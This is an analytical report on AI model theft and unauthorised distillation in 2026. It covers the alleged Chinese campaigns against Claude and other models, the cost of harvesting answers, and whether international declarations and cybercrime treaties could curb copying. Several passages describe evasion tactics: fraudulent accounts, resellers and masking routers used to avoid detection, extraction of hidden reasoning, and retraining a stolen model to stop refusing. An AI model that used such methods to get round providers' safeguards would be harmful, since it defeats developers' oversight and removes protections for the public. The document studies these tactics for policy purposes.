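# Can international treaties stop AI model theft? Treaties compared with law, contracts and technical defence

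## What it means to steal an AI model

AI model theft is the copying of an AI model without the permission of the company that built it. It became a matter of state policy in 2026, when American developers, and then the US government, accused a series of Chinese companies of copying frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Governments can respond with declarations, treaties, export controls, trade law or the courts, while companies can use contracts and their own security. Which of these could work depends largely on what the copier does, because people use "theft" for two very different acts.

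### Taking the file

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, stored in ordinary files. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts text well. Further training turns that ability into something useful. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

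A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable chips can run the model for any purpose without the developer's knowledge. Companies that sell access to a frontier model therefore keep the weights on servers they control and send customers only text. Weight theft means copying the file without permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access to the machines. The thief gets the exact model as it was on the day of the theft, but not the filters that the company runs on its servers, and can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests.

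Know-how can also leak, including training code, the recipe for mixing the data, and notes on which experiments failed. Engineers who change employers remember some of it. This is a lesser loss, since the recipient must still buy the chips and train the model, but the know-how can save the recipient many expensive mistakes.

### Training on the answers

The other route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without taking the teacher's file. Developers often do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. The technique is the same when the teacher belongs to a competitor that forbids it.

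Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. A developer who wants the student to be good at programming collects thousands or millions of programming tasks and sends each one to the teacher, which answers in text. The developer discards the bad answers, often using another model to grade them, and keeps the rest with their tasks. During training, the student receives a task and the opening of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the token the teacher produced more probable, then moves on to the next token.

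Call the question *x*, the teacher's answer *y*, with tokens numbered 1 to *T*, and the student's weights *θ*. The student's loss on that answer, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that token is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. If training lifts the probability to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.11.

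But the teacher computed more than the one word that it returned. It had a probability for every token in its vocabulary *V*, and a fuller version of distillation matches that whole table, here *q*:

$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose the teacher gives Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and a third word 0.03, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The loss is about 0.37, and training to reduce it also teaches the student how likely the teacher considers the wrong answer Sydney, which the word "Canberra" alone would not show.

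Averaged over many answers drawn from the teacher, the first loss equals the second plus a constant that does not depend on the student. A copier who sees only text is therefore training towards the same result, but with more noise and at a higher cost. Outsiders usually have to settle for text, because commercial services return words and, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The second loss, in this form, also requires the student and teacher to share a vocabulary. Someone who has stolen the weights can compute the full table of probabilities for any question.

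The most valuable text is often the reasoning trace, the intermediate working that a model produces before its final answer. Sunny Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, told Reuters that the reasoning behind an answer is much harder to teach than the answer (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Military Times, 2026). With the trace, the student model learns from every step instead of only the results.

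Companies sometimes use the word "distillation" for training that doesn't imitate another model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training another model. The formulas above don't describe that use, and "copy" isn't really the right word for it.

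### What the copy gets, and what it lacks

Distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model that costs less to run, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also qualified the gains in an April 2026 memo criticising the practice. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that he wrote of products that *appear* to perform comparably on *select* benchmarks. A model trained on questions much like a benchmark's will do well on that benchmark but may do much worse on other tasks.

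Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (September 2026) makes the stronger claim that general reasoning ability carries over into fields the harvested answers hardly touch, including dangerous ones in biology and hacking. Anthropic cites its own research for this and gives no test scores, so it's hard to know how large the effect is.

The company also says that its safeguards do not transfer to the student model. This is plausible. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests on the developer's servers, so they are not copied. Others are tendencies in the model itself to refuse certain requests, which a student learns only if its training examples include refusals. A copier has little reason to keep refusals in those examples, but can still add new safeguards to the copy.

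### The reported campaigns

The accusations made in 2026 concern collecting a model's answers rather than stealing its files. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told the US House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities and had found new ways to hide the activity, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked the source, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to a Reuters report in The News, a Pakistani newspaper. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

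Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A single request of this kind looks harmless, such as Anthropic's example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis with complete reasoning. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns because tens of thousands of variations arrived across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It tied the accounts to particular companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same actors. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved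 nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The Anthropic report of September has much larger figures. The table sets them beside those of February.

| Company (models) | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | not accused | over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
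| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million, though Anthropic gives no total. Alibaba accounts for four fifths of that. DeepSeek, the most famous name on the list, accounted for less than one percent of the February traffic.

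These figures come from Anthropic, the accuser, and outsiders can't check them because the logs are on its servers. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as an argument for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. This doesn't make the figures false, but it is a reason to ask what Anthropic counted.

Not every exchange was used as a training example. Zhipu used most of about three million exchanges to clean up material it had already harvested. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as their own, which would mean that part of the traffic was ordinary customer use. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these exchanges for training. The periods covered by the counts also overlap. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported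 that Anthropic had told two senators in June of 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba-linked actors, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The 151 million probably includes many of these, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

In July the US government also accused Moonshot by name. Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the company had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest generally available model, to develop it. He also wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes the post. There is some doubt about how much Fable contributed, because Anthropic had released it only in June, which gave Moonshot at most about six weeks to gather answers,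 train on them and release K3. In its September account of Moonshot, Anthropic doesn't mention Fable. It says the vast majority of requests in one relayed batch of almost 300,000 went to Opus, an older line, though Moonshot may well have used both.

In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It repeats the Fable charge against Moonshot. It also lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the R1 release, which the agencies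 date to early 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. This error doesn't discredit the whole advisory, but it does suggest that official backing doesn't guarantee a careful independent check.

The Chinese side denies the charges. Moonshot said its own innovations drove K3, Military Times reported. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and in the same statement called distillation widespread in both countries (translated in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, available from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). After the September advisory, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning spoke of groundless accusations and stigmatisation, according to *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk. None of these general denials explains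 the accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the 151 million, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Chinese documents provide some evidence of distillation that doesn't come from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found open descriptions of distilling American models, according to NDTV. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers described in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. An earlier Reuters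 review of more than 80 papers and patents found that a military intelligence unit had used GPT-3.5 to summarise source code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries.

These documents show that the practice is common and that a useful experiment can take thousands of answers rather than millions. They don't confirm the false accounts or the totals, or show that Beijing ordered any of it. The government papers encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

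Nobody outside the AI companies has the evidence to determine how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, argues only that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is easier to defend than the official's claim.

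### What the answers would cost

If each answer in the 16 million exchanges of February ran to 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $20 per million output tokens, that would cost $640,000.

Both assumptions could vary widely. If the copier gets long reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be $3.2 million. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), which takes the price from Fortune. At that rate, the original 32 billion tokens would cost $1.6 million. On the first set of assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $6 million. The estimate leaves out the price of input text, which can be large in programming work because the model reads a lot of code. It also ignores ways of paying less, some of them criminal. The three agencies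 describe whole teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions, and Anthropic describes stolen credit cards and access keys.

The answers are cheap on any of these figures. DeepSeek publicly quoted $5.6 million for training V3, which startled people because it was so low, and $640,000 is about a ninth of that. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data from distillation. That objection is weak if it refers to the price of buying the answers, since even ten billion tokens at $20 per million would add only $200,000. If the charge is right, DeepSeek would have saved the far larger sum that an American company spent on making the teacher model good enough to learn from.

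Providers also can't expect such a low price to deter copiers, who give up only when they stop getting answers or the answers stop being useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims early evidence that new measures to withhold answers or make them less useful cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99 percent.

### Whether copying through answers is theft

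News outlets and a think tank have used the word "steal" more freely than the officials who would have to prove it. The Washington Examiner wrote that the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing, and so did Nusca (2026) in Fortune's technology newsletter. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, titled its account of the February memo *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Kratsios used the word "distilled" in the passage of his post quoted at the time, and the three agencies write of malicious distillation and breaches of terms of use. In July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that *some* activities *could* amount to intellectual-property theft, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

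The argument against calling distillation theft is that the provider still has its model and sold the answers that the buyer learned from. Learning from a competitor's product is normal in most industries, and AI companies trained their own models on books and web pages whose authors had never agreed to it. In July 2026 an open letter on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, called distillation ordinary practice. Chinese officials have said much the same, and have added that American firms do it too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai instead questions the motive behind the April memo, which it describes as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests.

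Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the agencies concede the point in their opening paragraph. They accuse the Chinese companies of distilling models without permission, under false names, at enormous scale, and with special attention to reasoning that the provider had deliberately withheld. After the February disclosure, Fortune (2026) asked where the offence ends and industry practice begins. The answer depends on which of those complaints one has in mind.

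Distillation involves theft in the everyday sense when someone buys access to the model with a stolen credit card. Getting a model to reveal reasoning that its provider hides looks at least a little like taking a secret. But "theft" is a poor description of a customer buying ordinary answers at the list price and then using them in ways the provider's rules forbid. Doing this on a larger scale increases the harm but doesn't change the kind of act. Whether the answers have any legal protection depends on trade-secret and contract law. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more exact name, since lack of permission is the one thing all the disputed cases have in common. "Model theft" is still the usual term for both unauthorised distillation and the theft of model weights, and many people object to it because it groups the two together.

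What counts as theft would affect any agreement between governments. In Chengdu the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it constituted intellectual-property theft, without committing to anything. China could therefore promise to stop theft and still treat most of the traffic in the table as outside that promise. Chinese developers also seem unsure where the boundary lies. In recent months some have asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins, according to one person familiar with those discussions. The regulator did not respond to questions from Reuters.

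## What international agreements say about model theft

Six international texts come closest to dealing with model theft, and none of them mentions distillation. Four are non-binding declarations from 2026. The other two are cybercrime treaties, which require members to criminalise certain acts and help one another catch offenders. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, drew up the older treaty, the Budapest Convention, in 2001. The UN General Assembly adopted the newer one, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024.

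| Text | Who signed | Binding? | Weight theft | Distillation | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US and China | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 22 leaders, none from the US or China | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies; neither the US nor China | No | At most as a cyber incident to report | No | Nothing |
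| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | The US and nine partners; not China | No | Yes, as theft of sensitive technology | Arguable | Nothing |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | Around 80 member states, including the US; not China | Yes | The break-in is a crime; copying by an insider may not be | Only with stolen keys or similar | A dispute between states, no set penalty |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | Up to 95 signatories, including China | Only once 40 states ratify | As in the Budapest Convention | As in the Budapest Convention, and perhaps some deception | A dispute between states, no set penalty |

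### The declarations of 2026

The New Delhi Declaration is the only one of the four that both the US and China endorsed. It came out of a summit in India, where delegates met on 19 February, a week after OpenAI's memo about DeepSeek and four days before Anthropic accused three Chinese companies. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called it nonbinding and counted 88 countries and international organisations behind it, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government portal, gives 91. The full text, printed in NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and contains nothing about copying.

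The signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy for security, and take note of a shared library of tools. They go further on access, where they want AI resources to be cheaper and easier to get, and speak well of open-source applications. China could cite the access passages to defend distillation more easily than the United States could cite the security passage to oppose it.

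In September Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a statement about AI systems that bypass their safeguards and get into other people's computers. It does not mention model theft. It has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The leaders ask companies to test models before release and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The US, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, and the call is not binding regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

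The Paris Declaration of 9 November contains nothing on model theft. It is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. The Government of the Netherlands' copy of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but none of the Chinese developers that Anthropic and the US agencies have accused of copying. Anthropic and OpenAI complained most loudly of copying in 2026, but it is not publicly known whether they asked for a passage on model theft.

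Two passages of the Paris text come close to addressing model theft. The signatories see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would surely include a break-in in which someone copied a frontier model's weights. Reporting the break-in would warn other developers but would not recover the weights. The developers also acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. A thief with the weights could do this, but the passage is about what people do with a model once they have it, and the same sentence defends open-weight models.

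### The San Francisco Declaration and China's response

Of the four declarations, only the one from San Francisco contains the word "theft". The US signed it on 15 November with the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and Australia. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. The State Department published the text, and Tulsa Today reprinted it in full.

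The signatories mention theft in their definition of sensitive technologies, which covers goods, software, materials and knowledge "whose theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would bring a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The definition also includes technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could put the signatories' security at significant risk. Model weights fit easily because they are software or very close to it, and training recipes fit under knowledge.

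It is less clear whether the wording covers distillation. A signatory that wanted to include it could point to "acquisition by hostile actors", which needn't be unlawful, or treat harvesting reasoning traces as an unauthorised transfer of knowledge. Another signatory could reply that a company which sells answers has authorised the transfer of those answers. The signatories don't need to settle the point yet, because no duty depends on it. The ten governments define what needs protection and affirm that protecting it "is a shared endeavor", but the only concrete step they resolve to take is to set up working groups. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the signatories would work together to stop theft and smuggling, which goes further than the wording does.

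The declaration could still help its signatories. They reaffirm that cooperation matters in enforcing "our respective policies", meaning the laws and controls that each already has. If a reseller of false Claude accounts operated from one of the ten countries, Washington could ask that government to act, and the declaration would make the request harder to ignore. The local police would still need a local law that the reseller had broken. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with security and resilience, but none is specifically about theft. However, Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* described preventing the leakage of sensitive knowledge as a central objective.

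News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the US official in charge expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the signatories the following week.

China objected to the group but did not discuss theft. Asked about the declaration on 16 November, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings". Tseng reported her answer in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to Beijing, and VOA's account matches. Mao had no accusation to deny because the declaration doesn't name China.

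### The US–China talks

The United States and China also held talks on AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, and the White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the three-sentence passage, which does not mention copying. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two steps, keeps the term "AI", and does not mention copying either.

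The channel could conceivably carry news of some thefts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). The second category would include a criminal gang that stole a model's weights, but not an intelligence service or a company buying answers through a reseller. But Arab48 noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would qualify or which agencies would run the channel. VOA reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November.

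Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent had talked about finding ways for the two countries to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters of other talks on misuse. In an interview afterwards, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also called Chinese models used in cyberattacks "dangerous" and argued that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He isn't reported to have mentioned how Chinese companies train those models.

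Both governments already knew about the subject after the warning in Chengdu in July and the American agencies' advisory in September. Perhaps the leaders discussed it and left it out of their announcements. It is also poorly suited to talks of this kind, because both countries gain from an early warning about an AI system out of control, while China would give something up by agreeing to stop distillation.

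### What the cybercrime treaties make a crime

The two treaties have much the same core offences. According to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*, those in the UN treaty, popularly called the Hanoi Convention, range from illegal access and system interference to online child abuse and money laundering. Illegal access means intentionally entering all or part of a computer system "without right". A hacker who breaks into a developer's servers commits this offence by getting in, whatever they take afterwards. Another offence, illegal interception, would cover someone who captured the weights as they travelled between two data centres.

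Neither treaty makes copying data an offence in itself. The offence of interfering with data requires someone to damage, delete, alter or suppress it, and copying leaves the original unchanged. This leaves a gap for insiders, because an engineer who works with the weights and copies them onto a private drive had permission to enter the system. Some countries would treat the copying as going beyond that permission, and others would not. Trade-secret theft is the more natural charge, but neither treaty covers it.

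Breaking a provider's terms of service could arguably also count as access "without right". The official commentary on the Budapest Convention lists contracts among the possible sources of authority, so a customer who breaks one might have no right to access the service. Both treaties, however, allow a state to limit the offence to people who get round security measures. EU lawmakers went further in the preamble to their 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, writing that a breach of terms of service should not on its own lead to criminal liability. The US Supreme Court also took a narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police sergeant did not break the federal hacking law when he looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was entitled to use. An American prosecutor would have trouble asking a foreign government to treat a breach of terms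 as hacking when the same charge would probably fail in the US.

The campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies describe often involved more than a breach of terms. Using a stolen access key is access without right, just like using a stolen password, and paying with a stolen credit card is fraud almost everywhere. The law on false accounts is less clear. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the UN treaty has an offence that expressly covers deceiving someone about the facts through a computer system, if the deception causes a loss of property and the deceiver dishonestly seeks a gain. A Chinese laboratory that poses as a foreign retailer deceives Anthropic, which would otherwise have refused the sale. But Anthropic received the price it asked for, so a prosecutor would have to show that lost future business, or the value of the reasoning in the answers, is a loss of property, which looks hard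 to prove.

### Cooperation and extradition

Suppose American investigators trace a break-in to a rented server in another member state of the Budapest Convention. They call that country's contact point, which must be reachable at any hour, and ask it to have the server's logs preserved. The logs must be kept for at least sixty days, which gives the Americans time to request the contents formally. The other country's police obtain the logs under their own law and pass them on. If the evidence leads to a suspect in that country, the US can ask for extradition, provided that the crime carries a possible sentence of at least a year in both countries. The UN treaty sets up a similar procedure, and VNA's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime* lists extradition and mutual legal assistance among the treaty's contents.

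Under either treaty, a government can refuse a request for assistance that it considers harmful to its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It can also refuse to extradite its own citizens, though it must then put the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting state asks. Chinese law forbids extraditing Chinese citizens, and China has no extradition treaty with the US. If both countries joined the UN Convention and a Chinese citizen in China then stole a model's weights, the most the US could expect would be a Chinese prosecution. China's criminal code already punishes people who unlawfully obtain data from other people's computers, so the obstacle is China's unwillingness to prosecute, which a treaty can't change.

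Both treaties also target people who commit crimes, and they do not ban governments from spying. If an intelligence service stole a model's weights, the victim's government would have to ask the government behind the theft to investigate its own officers.

### Who has ratified

The US ratified the Budapest Convention in 2006, and Japan, the United Kingdom and most of Europe are also members. China and Russia have not joined. Russia instead proposed a UN treaty, which it originally wanted to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026). The resulting treaty is much narrower, covering hacking and fraud. Russia doesn't fully agree with this treaty either, and Meduza reported that it would go to the Russian parliament with reservations by the end of 2026.

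At the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 countries signed the UN Convention, including China but not the US. Estonia became the 78th signatory in June 2026, according to РАПСИ's *Эстония подписала Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026). In October, a Russian official gave the total as 95 in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). That would mean 17 new signatures in little over three months, compared with six in the previous eight months. A rush is plausible because signing closes on 31 December, but the figure comes from Russia, which proposed the treaty.

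A state that has signed the treaty but is still deciding whether to ratify it has to do little more than avoid defeating its purpose. The treaty takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification, and Vietnam's, in April 2026, was the third. In VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*, the Australian scholar Carl Thayer thought the remaining ratifications could arrive before the end of the year. That now looks optimistic, since Vietnam was still urging other states to hurry in late September, as Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam kêu gọi các quốc gia thành viên LHQ đẩy nhanh* (2026) reported. If the fortieth ratification came on the last day of December, the treaty would enter into force at the end of March 2027.

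Governments that want model copying added to the list of offences could propose it in the talks on a supplementary protocol, which the General Assembly provided for and which could add further crimes. This would be slow, because the treaty needs sixty members before they can consider a protocol for adoption, and states have trouble agreeing on much smaller questions. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe how states at a session in January failed to agree on the part that civil society groups should play in the members' meetings. Reopening the list would also give Russia another chance to ask for the offences it failed to get the first time.

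### What binds China

China has endorsed only one of the four declarations, the New Delhi one, which does not deal with theft. The ten governments that included theft in a declaration are the US and its partners, and none of them is accused in the 2026 campaigns. China has not joined the treaty that is in force, and the other treaty, which it has signed, has not taken effect. So none of the six texts currently obliges China to stop weight theft or distillation.

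China has older commitments relevant to model theft. In 2015, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking for commercial gain, but this was a political promise, not a treaty. China is legally required to protect trade secrets under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and under its 2020 trade agreement with the US. If the UN Convention takes effect and China ratifies it, China will also have to answer foreign requests for help with break-ins. The convention would change little for distillation through ordinary paid accounts, because the Chinese government could meet every duty in it and still let its companies train on Claude's answers.

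## Why a promise not to copy is hard to enforce

The United States and China could still sign the sentence that all six texts lack, a promise not to copy each other's AI models or let their companies do so. No court or police force could make either country keep it. States enforce arms control agreements mainly through reciprocity, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), so a state that cheats can expect the others to stop complying too. The argument that this would be too weak to prevent copying has six premises:

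1. Copying a model leaves little that an inspector could count.
2. Finding out who did it is slow, and the copier can deny it.
3. States do not treat espionage as clearly unlawful.
4. The country that is behind gains more from breaking the promise than the leader does.
5. Nobody can take back a copied model.
6. The two sides disagree about what the promise would forbid.

If these premises are right, a government that wants a rival's model loses little by making the promise or by breaking it. However, some of the premises are much stronger than others.

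### What an inspector could count

The best-known nuclear treaties limited large objects in known places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects many of these precedents to support its draft AI treaty. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most of their intermediate-range missiles, and each could inspect the other's former production sites for thirteen years. Inspectors at the gates could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

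Inspections at a facility's gates would not stop model theft, because the weights of a large model fit on a pocket-sized drive or can leave over a network. Distillation is even harder to detect from outside, because the copier receives only text.

Inspectors could instead search a company's training data for another model's answers. States seldom accept this kind of access, because monitoring that reveals enough to show a state is complying may also reveal enough to endanger it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave this reason in a 2020 paper on why arms control is so rare, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises it as a trade-off between transparency and security. An American inspector who read Moonshot's training data would learn much about how Moonshot builds its models, and a Chinese inspector at Anthropic would learn even more. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that the problem is worst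 when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when the technology is part of everything else a state does, both of which are true of AI.

The historical record fits this explanation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War. One is the Chemical Weapons Convention. The other, a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, has collapsed.

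But distillation does leave countable evidence in the provider's server logs. A treaty could let neutral experts examine them, so that governments at least no longer had to take the accuser's word. The provider would have to show the experts its customers' requests, though, and the experts couldn't tell from the logs what the copier did with the answers.

### Finding out who did it

Theft of model weights can go unnoticed because the thief takes a copy and the original stays on the developer's server. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. There may have been none, but undetected theft is also possible, since the same report warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. A thief who offered the stolen model to the public would risk someone recognising it, but an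 intelligence service could greatly reduce that risk by running the model only on its own machines.

Distillation is easier to attribute, at least to a company, because the copier's accounts leave traces with the provider. Attribution can also be fast. The White House accused Moonshot six days after the release of Kimi K3, but did not publish its evidence. A government that wants its allies to impose penalties has to convince them, and may have to reveal how its spies learned what they know. The accused can easily deny the copying.

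Attributing the copying to a government is even harder. Under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, a government is responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited cases, chiefly when the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. Nothing published in 2026 shows that the Chinese government ordered the distillation campaigns.

A well-drafted treaty could remove this last difficulty by making each government responsible for stopping its own companies from copying models. The Chemical Weapons Convention works this way, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American firms comply with it. Under such a treaty, the accuser would have to prove only that a Chinese company had copied a model and that the Chinese government had failed to act.

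### Spying in international law

A government that steals weights through its intelligence service may not be breaking international law. The usual starting point is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, written by experts convened by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, the manual holds that cyber espionage in peacetime isn't unlawful in itself, although the method might be. A spy who disabled a data centre's cooling to cover a theft could well violate the other country's sovereignty, but it is much less clear that quietly copying a file would. CCDCOE reports that most of the experts, though not all, thought that an espionage purpose doesn't make an otherwise illegal operation lawful.

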